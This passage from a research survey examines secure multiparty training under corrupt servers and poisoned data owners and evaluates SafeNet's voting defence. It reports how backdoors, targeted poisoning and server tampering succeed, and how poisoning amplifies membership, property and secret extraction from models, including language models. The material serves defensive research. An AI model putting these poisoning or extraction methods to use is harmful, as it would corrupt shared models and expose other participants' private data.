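Chaudhari and colleagues write out their security proof only for semi-honest servers, though they state that it extends to malicious ones. Their simulator plays the honest servers and gives them random shares. It then imitates each step of SafeNet's training protocol, in which the servers compute every model's predictions, measure its accuracy and compare this with a threshold. Finally, it gives the corrupt server the output shares that server would receive in the ideal world. This is fairly simple when the corrupt server follows the protocol, but with a malicious server, the simulator must also respond to any false message the server might send.

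The extension is plausible because the protocol consists of standard building blocks, such as multiplication and comparison, which have versions that are secure against malicious servers, and there are theorems about combining them. But F_pTrain always delivers its output, so for protocols that offer only security with abort, it would need the usual change that lets the adversary withhold the output.

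Other functionalities give the adversary an explicit role. In *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference* (2025), the functionality waits for the adversary to list the parties it controls. When one variant detects cheating, it aborts and identifies the cheater. This would not expose an owner whose data is poisoned, because that owner still follows the protocol.

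Whether servers are semi-honest or malicious affects both requirements. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) showed that a server can deviate from a semi-honest protocol to corrupt the model or extract training data, with essentially no risk of detection. A proof that f tolerates poisoned owners is of little use if a server can make the protocol compute something other than f. For the same reason, *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks* (2025) treats malicious servers as a separate case, in which it does not guarantee a correct result.

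### Does the functionality add anything?

F_pTrain computes an arbitrary function of whatever the owners submit. It contains no parameter t, no list of poisoned owners and no check on the data. One could therefore object that it is ordinary MPC under a new name, since the functionality in *SecureML* already worked this way and the auxiliary input could be part of the dataset.

Robustness to poisoning is a property of the function f, regardless of who computes it. Chaudhari and colleagues' proof supports the objection. They call F_pTrain the "standard ideal-world functionality", show that their protocol realises it, and cite a separate theorem about how well the vote withstands poisoned models.

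The argument for the new definition is that it requires designers to address poisoning themselves. They have to choose a particular f and prove that it tolerates t poisoned owners.

The second requirement also applies to the model trained inside the MPC, which may differ from the model described on paper. For undefended training, Chaudhari and colleagues replaced the logistic function with a three-part approximation, kept 16 binary digits after the point, and used randomised rounding after every multiplication. A robustness proof that assumes exact arithmetic would not automatically apply to a model trained this way.

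The objection seems right that the functionality adds little beyond an explicit place for submitted models. The definition's main addition is the second requirement. The two requirements can be proved separately, so designers don't need a new robustness proof each time they change the protocol. But the definition can be no more precise than its notion of robustness, "correct predictions on new samples with high probability", which is not very precise.

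### A checklist for specifying the adversary

Before running SafeNet, the participants have to agree on N, T, t and whether the servers might be malicious. Nobody can verify these numbers afterwards, so the participants should state their assumptions explicitly. The table lists the questions a full specification has to answer.

| Question | Answer in Chaudhari and colleagues' definition |
|---|---|
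| Who can be corrupt? | Servers and data owners |
| How may each behave? | Servers are semi-honest or malicious; poisoned owners submit anything and then take no further part |
| How many can be corrupt? | Up to T of N servers and, separately, up to t of m owners |
| Can one organisation be both owner and server? | Not specified |
| When does the attacker choose? | Before the protocol starts, for servers |
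| What does it know? | Everything at its servers and owners; other knowledge not specified |
| What does it want? | To learn honest owners' data or cause wrong predictions |
| What counts as failure? | Learning more, or doing more to the computation, than in the ideal world; a model that does not predict new samples correctly with high probability |

The answer to the first question leaves out whoever decides which owners may join. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) considers a malicious server that selects the participants and can fill the group with fake ones (a Sybil attack). If an attacker can register seventeen invented hospitals, it is not safe to assume that at most three of the twenty are poisoned.

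The limit on corrupt servers can fail in a similar way. The NIST taxonomy (Vassilev et al., 2025) includes attackers who modify source code, for example in an open-source library. If all three servers run the same tampered library, the attacker may in effect have corrupted all three, even if their operators are honest and independent.

Labels such as "semi-honest" aren't enough to answer the second question. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025) uses two servers and allows a client to be semi-honest and malicious at once. Such a client follows the protocol, tries to learn other clients' data and submits harmful updates. Either server may collude with curious clients to learn private data. A full specification would also state whether the server may help those clients poison the model.

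NIST distinguishes attackers by how much they know. White-box attackers know everything about the system, black-box attackers know little or nothing and can at most send queries, and gray-box attackers are in between. An attacker that runs a server can hardly be black-box, because it needs to know the training algorithm to take part. In the example with twenty hospitals, the attacker is gray-box because it knows the algorithm and its own data but not the honest hospitals' data or the model's weights. A robustness theorem that allows arbitrary poisoned inputs also covers white-box attackers.

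Some attack goals require further powers. NIST notes that a backdoor attack needs control over test data as well as training data, because the attacker has to add the trigger to the input. A definition that includes backdoors should therefore let the attacker submit or alter queries. Chaudhari and colleagues test backdoors but do not list this power in their definition. They describe a stronger adversary that also tries to learn about the owners' datasets from the trained model's output.

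What counts as failure probably matters most. Mahloujifar and colleagues define the confidence of a training protocol as

Conf(α) = Pr[Risk(h) ≤ α],

which is the probability that the trained model h has an error rate of at most α. They also define the average error on one particular input, taken over the possible results of training.

The same attack can score very differently on these measures. With α = 5%, the backdoored digit classifier would count as a success, even though it misclassified all of the attacker's target images. An attack on one patient's scan would also barely change the error rate, but it would greatly increase the average error on that scan.

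If "new samples" means ordinary test images, then even the undefended digit classifier is robust to the backdoor attack. Chaudhari and colleagues clearly don't intend this reading, since they count the backdoor as a successful attack. To exclude it, the definition would have to specify that new samples include inputs with a trigger and inputs that the attacker has singled out.

### When data owners run the servers

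Chaudhari and colleagues describe owners and servers as separate sets. In practice, three of the twenty hospitals might run the three servers. An attacker that takes over one of those hospitals then controls both a dataset and a server.

With t = 3 and T = 1 again, 51 of the 1,140 ways to pick three hospitals include exactly two that run servers, and one includes all three. These 52 sets, less than 5% of the total, break the limit on corrupt servers. Random failures would rarely produce one of these sets, but a deliberate attacker would pick one and read everybody's data. If the attacker can take over any hospitals it likes, the system tolerates only as many as the smaller of t and T, which is one.

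The hospitals could avoid the problem by having organisations that contribute no data run the servers. Otherwise they need a protocol with T at least as large as t. A protocol that assumes an honest majority needs 2t + 1 servers, or seven for t = 3. One that tolerates a dishonest majority needs only t + 1, or four, but a cheating server may be able to stop the computation. Either option is likely to be slower than using three servers.

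Assuming semi-honest servers also becomes harder to justify. Under that assumption, a hospital would falsify its records but still run its server faithfully. This could happen if a dishonest employee had access to the records but not to the server, but an attacker who controlled the whole hospital would have no reason to run the server faithfully.

If all twenty hospitals run servers, every corrupt hospital counts towards both the limit on corrupt servers and the limit on poisoned datasets. An honest-majority protocol can keep the data private with up to nine corrupt hospitals. But if honest models are wrong on 20% of new samples, SafeNet's theorem guarantees robustness only with up to seven. With eight or nine, the honest hospitals' data would still be private, but the theorem would no longer guarantee that the model is robust.

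The gap is wider for protocols that tolerate a dishonest majority. Helen protects an honest party's data even if all the others are malicious. But if nineteen of twenty hospitals are corrupt, a training algorithm that can't identify the honest one is unlikely to produce a good model. Systems without separate servers, such as the one in *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (Franzese, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023), therefore need separate stated limits on the number of corrupt parties, one for privacy and one for model quality.

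## What can corrupt servers and poisoned owners do together that neither can do alone?

Chaudhari and colleagues assume that owners upload their data once and then take no further part. In that setting, a corrupt server cannot help a poisoned owner choose its poison, provided that the protocol is secure against whatever the server does. They don't state this, but it follows from their definition.

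### When working together gains nothing

The attacker could wait until the honest owners' shares reach its server, then choose its poisoned data by a rule that depends on what the server has seen. If the protocol is secure, the simulator from the security proof can convincingly fake everything the server sees without access to the honest data. So an attacker without a server could run the simulator, apply the same rule to its output and do just as well on average. If the rule picks at random among several datasets, always submitting the one most likely to succeed works at least as often.

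Suppose the attacker's server holds the first share from the owner who split 42 into 17, 90 and 35. The attacker has two poisoned datasets, one that works 60% of the time and one that works 40% of the time. It submits the first if its share is even and the second if it is odd. The share is even half the time whatever the secret is, so the attack works 50% of the time. The attacker would do better to ignore the share and always submit the first dataset.

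Once training starts, the server sees more messages, but the poisoned owners can no longer change their data in response. Under security with abort, a malicious server might still stop the run, so an attacker would like to cancel every run in which its poison failed and force the others to start again. If the servers keep the model in shares, one server's share doesn't show whether a backdoor works, so the attacker would be cancelling runs without knowing whether the poison had failed. If the protocol publishes the model, however, the attacker may see it first, test its backdoor and abort if the test fails. In this case combining the two powers helps the attacker, and guaranteed output delivery would prevent the attack.

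The argument also fails when owners contribute repeatedly, as in federated learning, because the adversary can use each round's model to design the next round's poison. And it fails when a server cheats in ways the protocol was not designed to withstand.

### A malicious server in a semi-honest protocol

In a protocol that is secure only against semi-honest servers, a malicious server can often add an error to the result of a multiplication. In the earlier example, three servers computed shares of 42 × 25, which is 50 modulo 100. If one server adds 7 to its share, the product becomes 57. The server has not learned either factor, so it cannot adapt the error to them. But the other servers cannot detect the error, because any number is a plausible share.

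Jagielski and colleagues showed that such blind errors can do more than damage the model indiscriminately. A server cannot see the numbers, but it knows the training algorithm and therefore what each multiplication is for. Well-placed errors can push the model's weights in a fixed direction, or magnify or cancel the effect of particular training examples.

The experiments simulated MPC training on ordinary numbers instead of running a real protocol, and allowed errors only where a corrupt server could introduce them. The data were pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST), census records, shopping records (Purchase) and hospital records (Texas). In most experiments, the training set had 20,000 records and the attacker had another 20,000. The models were small (logistic regression or two-layer neural networks), so the results may not carry over to large networks.

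The server could plant a backdoor without any poisoned data. In logistic regression, the backdoor worked on at least 99.96% of inputs with the trigger, and accuracy fell by about one percentage point at most. In neural networks, it worked on 90% of the clothing images and on all inputs from the other two datasets tested, and accuracy fell by up to four points. As Chaudhari and colleagues mention, Escudero and colleagues had already shown that a malicious party in a semi-honest protocol can backdoor a support vector machine, another simple classifier.

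The server could also make the model reveal more about its training data. In membership inference, an attacker tries to learn whether a particular record was in the training set, which for hospital data may reveal a diagnosis. An attacker can always identify more members by answering "yes" more often, so researchers fix the false-positive rate, here at one in every thousand non-members. For logistic regression on the Texas data, the attack identified 3.0% of members without tampering and 76.0% with it. Gains elsewhere were smaller, with the rate rising from 1.9% to 4.5% for logistic regression on the shopping data and from 0.2% to 2.3% for the neural network on clothing. Model accuracy fell by no more than two points on clothing, but by eight on average for the neural network on the shopping data.

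Some attacks were easier to notice. In one, the server turned part of the model's weights into a near copy of a training image, with an average error of 1.7% of the brightness range for logistic regression. This reduced accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing among ten types of clothing. The attacker needs to see the finished weights, so the attack would not work directly where the servers keep the model in shares. In another experiment, five parties each contributed 1,000 census records from a different American state. The server lowered a neural network's accuracy by 7.2 percentage points for California and by an average of 2.7 points for the other states. To single out California, it had to know which training records came from there.

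### A direct test of collusion

A server working alone cannot see a training example's label, so it can magnify the example's effect only in the direction of one fixed label. A poisoned owner knows the labels of its own examples and can pass them to the server. The server can in turn influence the training, which the owner cannot do alone.

To test this combination, Jagielski and colleagues picked five test examples as targets for misclassification. The poisoned owner submitted between 2 and 10 mislabeled examples for each target, and in half of the comparison the server magnified their effect. The table gives the share of targets that the model misclassified as intended.

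| Data and model | Poison alone | Poison and tampering | Accuracy, poison alone | Accuracy, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, logistic regression | 4% | 72% | 84% | 83% |
| Texas, logistic regression | 8% | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Purchase, logistic regression | 0% | 72% | 70% | 69% |
| Clothing, neural network | 36% | 52% | 86% | 75% |
| Texas, neural network | 28% | 94% | 58% | 56% |
| Purchase, neural network | 36% | 90% | 54% | 41% |

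The results for logistic regression don't prove that the attacker needs both to corrupt the server and to poison data. In a separate experiment, a corrupt server made logistic regression misclassify all five targets without any poisoned data. Jagielski and colleagues also deliberately used too little poison for a strong attack, and they say that with more, the poisoned owner would not have needed the server's help.

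The neural networks are a better test of collusion, because the server's solo method for targeted attacks did not extend to them. Jagielski and colleagues believe that another of their methods might, but they tried it only for backdoors. On two of the three datasets, the combined attack lowered the neural network's accuracy by 11 and 13 points, which somebody would probably notice. The best evidence that collusion helps is therefore the network trained on the Texas data, where the attack's success rate rose from 28% to 94% and accuracy fell by only two points. Magnifying poisoned examples that contained a backdoor mostly produced inaccurate models.

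The main demonstrated benefit of collusion is that the attacker needs fewer poisoned records. This matters if the poisoned owner has few records, or if the other participants limit how many it may submit. It matters less under Chaudhari and colleagues' definition, which counts poisoned owners rather than poisoned records and lets those owners submit anything.

### Would a server with a reputation cheat?

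Jagielski and colleagues conclude that training needs protocols secure against malicious servers, which would stop all of these attacks. With such a protocol, the argument from the start of this section applies again, and the server can no longer help the poisoned owner.

The case against full protection from malicious servers is that server operators have good reason not to cheat and that the protection is expensive. Well-known organisations usually run the servers, and one caught cheating could lose its customers and face lawsuits. In the digit experiments described earlier, the three-server protocol that withstood malicious servers took about twelve times as long as the semi-honest one. A group of hospitals with a small budget may realistically have to choose between a semi-honest protocol and no joint model.

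The weak point in this argument is that the threat of a scandal deters cheating only if the cheating can be detected. Jagielski and colleagues put the risk of detection at essentially zero for their stealthier attacks. The errors are hidden in shares that look random, and in several experiments accuracy barely changed. Even a drop of 13 points might not expose the culprit, since the participants could blame the data. An intruder who has broken into a respectable company's server also has no reputation to protect. Reputation probably matters more where outside auditors can check which program each server ran.

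Protecting only the steps where errors do the most harm may be a compromise that needs less computation than protecting every step. To magnify an example's effect, the server has to tamper with the function that turns the model's raw scores into probabilities. In one earlier system, that function took less than 1% of the computing time, so a secure version would add little. According to Jagielski and colleagues, securing the function would stop the collusion attack, the membership attack and the attack on California. It would not stop a server from pushing the weights in a fixed direction, because those errors can enter through many other multiplications. They suggest checking a random fraction of the multiplications but don't know how to build a protocol that does so, and they warn that attackers might adapt to partial protection.

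### How poisoned data makes a model leak

Even with full protection against malicious servers, the finished model reveals something about its training data, and a poisoned owner can make it reveal more. The owner only has to choose its data well and then query the model, which participants can normally do.

*Property Inference from Poisoning* (Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar, 2021) was the first paper to study poisoning for this purpose. In one of its examples, several small companies pool their emails to train a spam filter. One company wants to know how often the others' emails are negative in tone, which might show that their business is going badly. Learning such a statistic about the training data as a whole is called property inference.

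In a simplified example, an attacker wants to know whether the other hospitals have more than 100 patients with a certain condition, nearly all of whom are labeled "high risk". It poisons the training data by submitting 100 invented patients with the condition, labeled "low risk". If the honest hospitals have fewer such patients, the invented ones outnumber them, and the model will tend to predict low risk for anyone with the condition. If they have more, the model will tend to predict high risk. The attacker can therefore learn the answer from the model's predictions.

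Chase and colleagues poisoned about 10% of the training data and could then tell a lower frequency from a higher one, such as 5% from 10%, with more than 90% accuracy, using only the predicted labels. They also added a random feature to the data that was unrelated to the prediction task. An earlier attack that could read all of the model's weights was barely better than guessing when it inferred this feature's frequency, whereas theirs was almost always right. So poisoning can create a leak as well as worsen an existing one.

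Ten per cent of the data corresponds to two owners out of twenty. *SNAP* (Chaudhari, Abascal and colleagues, 2022) needed much less. On census data, its attack could tell with 96% accuracy whether 1% or 3.5% of the records had a given property, after poisoning only 0.4% of the training set. It was also 56.5 times faster than the earlier attack, because the attacker had to train at most four practice models of its own instead of hundreds or thousands. Eight poisoned records were enough to tell with over 95% accuracy whether a property occurred in the data at all.

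*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that property inference is not a significant threat to privacy because it reveals a fact about a whole dataset rather than about any person in it, unless the dataset describes only one or a few people, as with the health measurements on somebody's phone. That seems right for patients, but the owners in private collaborative learning are often competitors, who may want to hide exactly these facts about their datasets. Chase and colleagues give sales figures and the volume of different transactions as examples. They also point out that differential privacy, the standard protection for individual records, does not protect such totals.

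### Finding out about individuals

Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022), in *Truth Serum*, used poisoning to learn about individual records. Their attacker adds data to the training set once and can then only query the model, like a poisoned owner in outsourced MPC. They tested image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Adding eight poisoned copies of a target image, about 0.03% of the training data, raised the share of members that the attacker identified from 7% to 59%, again with one false alarm per thousand non-members.

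The poisoned copies show the target image with a wrong label, which makes it easier to tell whether the real image was in the training data. For one photograph of a ship, an unpoisoned model was at least 99.98% confident in the right label whether or not it had trained on that photograph, so its confidence did not reveal membership. With 16 poisoned copies added, the confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% if the real photograph was in the training data and between 0% and 2.4% if it was not. Any confidence above 2.4% therefore showed that the photograph was in the data. The poison turns an ordinary record into an outlier, and training on a record changes a model's predictions much more when that record is an outlier. The tampering servers of Jagielski and colleagues used the same effect to make membership inference more successful without any poison.

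This means people with unremarkable records lose the most privacy. Among the 5% of images that were hardest to identify without poisoning, four poisoned copies raised the attacker's success rate from 0.1% to 43%. Tramèr and colleagues also used poisoning to infer hidden attributes, such as a person's gender in census data, and to extract secret numbers from language models. For a six-digit number, the attacker needed a median of 230 guesses with poisoning, compared with 9,018 without it.

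These attacks aim at a target that the attacker already partly knows. A hospital could use one to check whether a particular patient appears in another hospital's data, but not to browse that data. Tramèr and colleagues also tried an untargeted attack, in which one of two parties contributes half of the training data and poisons all of that half to try to expose all of the other party's records. This attack worked less well, raising the share of members identified from 9% to 16%.

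They conclude from this that neural networks make "poor ideal functionalities". Secure computation was originally meant for functions whose output reveals a known and limited amount of information. In the classic example, two millionaires learn which of them is richer and nothing else. Nobody can say in advance how much a neural network will reveal, and one party can make it reveal more by choosing its input. The security proof still holds, but it guarantees the honest owners less than they may assume.

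### Attacks that need less knowledge

*TabPATE* (2026) extends these results to newer models that make predictions from labelled examples supplied with the query, instead of training on them first. Twenty mislabelled copies of a target record raised the average score of a membership attack from 0.73 to 0.96, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The attack became essentially perfect on credit records but reached only 0.83 on blood donation records.

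In other recent attacks, the attacker no longer needs to know the target. Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, assume that the attacker knows only the layout of a record, such as a form with a field for a social security number. The attacker submits decoys with the same layout and random numbers, built to make the model worse at predicting such numbers in general. The model can then fit the honest owner's record only by memorising it. With poisoned data alone, the attacker extracted up to 86% of the secrets from language models, though it had to prepare the decoys on a model with the same architecture as the victim's. In federated learning, where a single malicious client could also manipulate its own training, it extracted up to 100%. Differential privacy kept the models from printing the secrets, but Al Mamun and colleagues could still recover them by comparing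 how well the model predicted different candidates.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) goes further and assumes that the attacker knows only the subject area. Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned language models on about 5,000 mathematics or programming questions from many contributors. Fifty examples from the attacker taught the model to produce a question when asked for one on a given topic, and the model then also produced other contributors' questions. For one model, the share of those questions that the attacker recovered almost word for word rose from 2.38% to 8.84%.

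The effect varied a lot between models. With 100 poisoned examples, another model's rate rose only from 2.31% to 2.77%, and a third's from 1.19% to 1.28%. The poisoned examples were hard to spot because they looked like ordinary questions and answers. The best filter Furukawa and Oprea tried caught 39% of them.

In *SoK*, Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 papers in which poisoning helps a later attack and found a common cause. Poison makes some records or groups of records more unusual, and models tend to memorise unusual records. They therefore predicted that poison would not help an attacker copy a model by training another on its answers, because the copy learns rare cases badly. They report that experiments with backdoored image classifiers matched this prediction.

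Poison can also mislead whoever is trying to learn about the data. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025), in *What Really is a Member?*, poisoned the training data of language models so that membership tests performed well below random guessing. An author could use this to make it look as if a model had trained on a book that was never in its data. In collaborative training, a poisoned owner could perhaps frame another owner similarly, for instance by making a test falsely indicate that a hospital had contributed records it had promised to leave out.

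## How does a vote among locally trained models resist both?

Most attacks described so far exploit a joint model, whose weights depend on every owner's data. SafeNet replaces the joint model with a majority vote among models that the owners train separately, so an owner with poisoned data can corrupt only its own model.

### Training and prediction

Each owner sets aside some of its records for validation (a tenth, in the experiments) and trains a model on the rest, using its own computers and no cryptography. It then splits the model's weights and the validation records into shares and sends the shares to the servers, after which it can go offline.

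The servers pool the validation records and test every model on them. For each model, they compute its predictions on shares, count how many match the labels, and compare the accuracy with a threshold the owners agreed on beforehand. The result is a bit, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. This bit also stays in shares, so no server learns which models failed.

The servers therefore can't delete a failed model, so they cancel its votes. When a client submits a query, the servers start with a count of zero for each class. They compute each model's prediction as a list with a 1 for the predicted class and a 0 for every other class, multiply the list by the model's bit and add it to the counts. They then find the class with the highest count and send the client their shares of the answer.

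Suppose five hospitals' models classify a scan as malignant or benign. Three predict malignant and two predict benign, but one of the two that predict benign failed the accuracy test, so its list (0, 1) becomes (0, 0) and the counts are 3 to 1. The client learns the answer, "malignant", but not the counts.

### Why each poisoned owner gets only one vote

A poisoned owner can submit any weights, without training a model at all. But the servers convert each model's scores into a vote, which is always a 1 for one class and a 0 for every other, however large the winning score. If the servers averaged the scores instead, a model that gave one class a score of a million could outweigh all the others. With voting, t poisoned owners control at most t votes on any query, and they lose whenever enough honest models agree on the right class.

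The accuracy test contributes little to this, because a backdoored model behaves normally on clean records and therefore passes. Chaudhari and colleagues had their poisoned owners train on a mixture of clean and poisoned images so that their models would pass, and their robustness proof assumes that every poisoned model does. The test mainly removes useless models, including those of honest owners with very unusual data.

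Poisoned owners can also submit mislabelled validation records to make honest models score poorly. To limit this, SafeNet assumes that all owners contribute the same number of records. If two of ten owners are poisoned, they supply a fifth of the records. An honest model that is 80% accurate on the other records then still scores 64%, even if it disagrees with the label on every poisoned record. This is a reason to set the threshold low. Chaudhari and colleagues set it at 30% in their worked example, a task with ten classes.

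Secret sharing protects against corrupt servers, which see only shares of the models, the validation records and the queries. Because the owners train alone, a malicious server cannot tamper with training, so the attacks that Jagielski and colleagues demonstrated do not apply. It could still tamper with the vote. In a semi-honest protocol with twenty owners, a server could decide every prediction by adding 20 to its share of one class's count. SafeNet therefore needs a protocol secure against malicious servers, unless the participants trust the server operators to follow the protocol.

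Voting also blocks some of the leaks described in the previous section. A poisoned owner can't make another hospital's model more revealing by submitting mislabelled copies of a patient's record, because that model never trains on them. However, the attacker could use its own models' votes to bring the count close to a tie, and the outcome would then show how a single honest model voted. The servers can add random noise to the counts before they pick the winner, which limits what anyone can learn about one owner's model.

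### Two earlier ensembles

SafeNet combines ideas from two designs published in 2021, one for privacy and one for robustness.

*CaPC Learning* (Choquette-Choo, Dullerud et al., 2021) lets hospitals use each other's models to label scans. A hospital that is unsure about a scan encrypts it and sends it to the others, which run their own models on the encrypted scan. For each vote, the asking hospital and the answering hospital each hold one share. The answering hospitals send their shares to a helper, the privacy guardian, which sums them and adds random noise. The guardian and the asking hospital then jointly compute the winning label, which only the asking hospital learns. That hospital can add the scan and the label to its training data to improve its own model.

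In an experiment with 50 parties and the CIFAR-10 photographs, the parties that made about 550 queries each gained 4.09 percentage points of accuracy on average. Predictions on encrypted inputs took 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary ones. All the answering parties have to be online for every query, whereas data owners in SafeNet can leave after uploading.

CaPC depends on everyone following the protocol. Each answering hospital sends its own share of the vote to the guardian, so a malicious one could add 50 to a class's count and outvote everybody. SafeNet avoids this by having the servers do all the counting. According to Chaudhari and colleagues, CaPC also can't guarantee robustness because the hospitals retrain on one another's labels. A false label has to win a vote before it can do harm, but after that the honest models are no longer independent of the attacker.

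The other design comes from federated learning. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) trains many models, each on a random group of k clients, and lets the models vote. With 1,000 clients, 20 of them malicious, 500 models and k = 10, the certified accuracy on handwritten digits was 88%, meaning that the ensemble provably classified 88% of the test images correctly whatever the malicious clients did. Ordinary federated learning had a certified accuracy of zero with a single malicious client.

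Increasing the group size k produces more accurate models but puts each malicious client in more groups. With k = 10, when 20 clients are malicious, about 18% of all possible groups contain at least one of them, and when 61 are malicious, about 47% do. At 61, the attacker controls nearly half the votes, and the certified accuracy in the experiment had fallen to zero.

SafeNet's robustness argument is the same as Cao and colleagues' with k = 1, where each owner affects exactly one model. Cao and colleagues did not consider this case, since the purpose of federated learning is to combine clients' data. Their proof also assumes that a central server runs the training honestly, so it covers only malicious clients.

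Chaudhari and colleagues compared the two designs on handwritten characters from 100 writers, treating each writer as an owner and setting k to 2 or 4. SafeNet kept a higher certified accuracy when many owners were poisoned. The comparison may somewhat favor SafeNet, because both ensembles were given 100 models so that predictions would take equally long. Cao and colleagues had found that the certified accuracy of their design rose significantly with 500 models instead of 100, since a small number of models allows only a cautious estimate of how a vote among all possible groups would turn out.

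### How well it withstood the attacks

Chaudhari and colleagues tested SafeNet with the same attacks and MPC protocols as undefended training, with one corrupt server in each case. The digits again had 20 owners and the clothing data ten. The other datasets were census records, with 20 owners, and CIFAR-10, with ten. The mix of classes differed moderately between owners.

On the digits 1 and 7, the backdoor always succeeded against undefended training with one poisoned owner, but never succeeded against the vote with up to nine of the 20 owners poisoned. Nine is the most that a vote among 20 could withstand. If all nine poisoned models vote for 7, one mistake among the eleven honest models produces a tie, and two give 7 the majority. So the honest models must have been almost unanimous on every target image, which is plausible only because 1s and 7s are so easy to tell apart.

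Targeted attacks succeeded more often on images that a model had classified with low confidence. With one poisoned owner, the attacker caused the intended misclassification on 21% of these images, compared with 94% without a defense. The table shows the success rates on harder tasks, also with one poisoned owner.

| Task and model | Owners | Backdoor | Targeted, confident images | Targeted, uncertain images |
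|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten digits, logistic regression | 20 | 4% | 1% | 10% |
| Clothing, one hidden layer | 10 | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| Clothing, two hidden layers | 10 | 0% | 0% | 46% |
| Clothing, three hidden layers | 10 | 0% | 0% | 32% |

The last column makes the attack look more effective than it is. One poisoned model can move a vote from the right class to a wrong one, which narrows the lead by at most two votes. The attack can only succeed where the honest models were already wrong or nearly split, so some of the cases counted as successes would have happened without it. On the census records, SafeNet misclassified more than half of the uncertain targets before any poisoning, and Chaudhari and colleagues left that test out.

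They also tested a stronger attacker that can poison a different set of owners for each test example and control how their models vote. This attacker did about as well on the digits 1 and 7 as the ordinary attacks had. On all ten digits, with nine of 20 owners poisoned, it succeeded on at most half of the targets. On clothing, SafeNet withstood up to four poisoned owners out of ten for the backdoor and for random or confident targets, but not for uncertain ones. These results matter more than those for the particular attacks because they don't depend on the poisoner's skill.

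### Fast training, slow prediction

SafeNet's servers only compute each model's prediction on each validation record, without updating any weights on shares. If ten owners each contribute a tenth of their data for validation, the servers compute as many predictions as in one pass over the full dataset. The table compares this with ten passes of undefended training.

| Task | Servers | Undefended training | SafeNet | Speed-up |
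|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | Two, semi-honest | 1,518 s | 57 s | 26 times |
| Digits 1 and 7 | Three, malicious | 325 s | 9.4 s | 34 times |
| Ten digits | Three, semi-honest | 2,436 s | 10 s | 243 times |
| Census records | Three, malicious | 2,232 s | 180 s | 12 times |
| Clothing, three hidden layers | Four, malicious | 13,925 s | 356 s | 39 times |

In the last of these experiments, the servers also exchanged 36 times less data, about 76 gigabytes instead of 2,800. The times exclude the owners' local training, which should be quick for models this small because it uses no cryptography. The servers' work could shrink further, because it is proportional to the number of validation records and SafeNet may need far less than a tenth of the data for validation. In the worked example with ten owners, two of them poisoned, the proof requires fewer than a hundred validation records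 in total.

Predictions are slower because the servers have to run every model. For the clothing network, a prediction took 26 milliseconds on average, compared with 3.5 for a single joint model. At that rate, the extra prediction time would cancel out the time saved in training after about 600,000 queries. A hospital consortium might never reach that number, but a popular online service could reach it within days. Prediction time also grows with the number of owners, so the trade-off would be much worse with hundreds of models.

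In many applications, the servers can avoid most of this extra work through transfer learning, in which every owner retrains only the last layers of the same public model. The servers run the shared layers once per query and pass the result to each owner's last layers. On the clothing dataset, this made SafeNet's predictions only 1.62 times slower than a single model's, instead of about eight times. With ResNet-50, a large image network, the extra time was too small to measure, and the servers exchanged 0.1% more data.

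### What owners lose by not pooling their data

SafeNet loses almost no accuracy on the simpler tasks. It was 88.7% accurate at classifying the ten digits, compared with 89.1% for the undefended joint model. At classifying clothing using networks with three hidden layers, SafeNet was slightly more accurate, at 84.4% to 84.1%, possibly because owners who train locally can use exact functions where the servers have to use approximations.

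On CIFAR-10, a harder dataset, ten owners retrained the last layer of ResNet-50, and their models were 54.0% accurate on average. The vote raised this to 62.8%, compared with 65% for a model retrained on the pooled data. But SafeNet's worst-case accuracy was 51.9% with one poisoned owner and 39.8% with two. Since 51.9% is below the average for a single model, an owner who feared just one poisoned partner would get a better guarantee by using its own model alone. Real attackers would probably do less damage than this, but the result shows how quickly the protection weakens when honest models often disagree.

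This is a serious limitation for private collaborative learning, since many organisations join because their own data are inadequate. A hospital with five patients who have a rare disease can't train a useful model of it, and a vote among twenty such hospitals won't produce one either. The digit experiments suited SafeNet well because each owner had a few thousand images and a simple model to train.

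Voting also fails when the owners' data differ too much, because an honest model trained without any shoes, for example, will misclassify every shoe. Chaudhari and colleagues varied how unevenly the types of clothing were spread among the ten owners. SafeNet remained reasonably robust with quite uneven data, but not in the most extreme case, where most owners had examples of only a few types. In that case, the models' average accuracy on the pooled validation records was 17%, compared with 10% for guessing.

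Chaudhari and colleagues recommend against using SafeNet in such cases. They point out that the owners can find this out quickly, because training takes little time, and then switch to ordinary MPC training. Switching would give them a better model but remove their protection against poisoning. The advice to try SafeNet first is sound, but it doesn't help owners with very different data who also distrust one another.

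Some owners may lack the computing power to train a model. They can instead send the servers shares of their training data, and the servers train a separate model for each of them, so each owner still has one vote. When two of the ten owners in the clothing experiment did this, SafeNet was still 1.82 times faster than undefended training on three servers. However, this option brings back training on shares, which a malicious server in a semi-honest protocol could tamper with.

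### Newer ways to vote

Later work on voting has mostly dealt with differing data. *FLCert* (2022) includes a version that divides clients into groups by a hash of their user IDs and trains one model per group. Each client still affects only one vote, and malicious clients can't choose their group because their IDs are fixed. But a random group may lack some classes.

*CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) forms the groups deliberately. Every client first trains briefly on its own data, and the server sorts the clients into types by how their models changed. It then builds each group from clients of different types. In the experiments, 100 clients each had images of only two of the ten digits, and the server formed 20 groups of five. The figures below are for 50 training images per client.

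| How clients are grouped | Accuracy without attack | Malicious clients tolerated with certified accuracy above 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Similar clients together | 26.7% | none |
| At random (*FLCert*) | 89.7% | 2 |
| Different clients together (CARVY-FL) | 90.2% | 5 |

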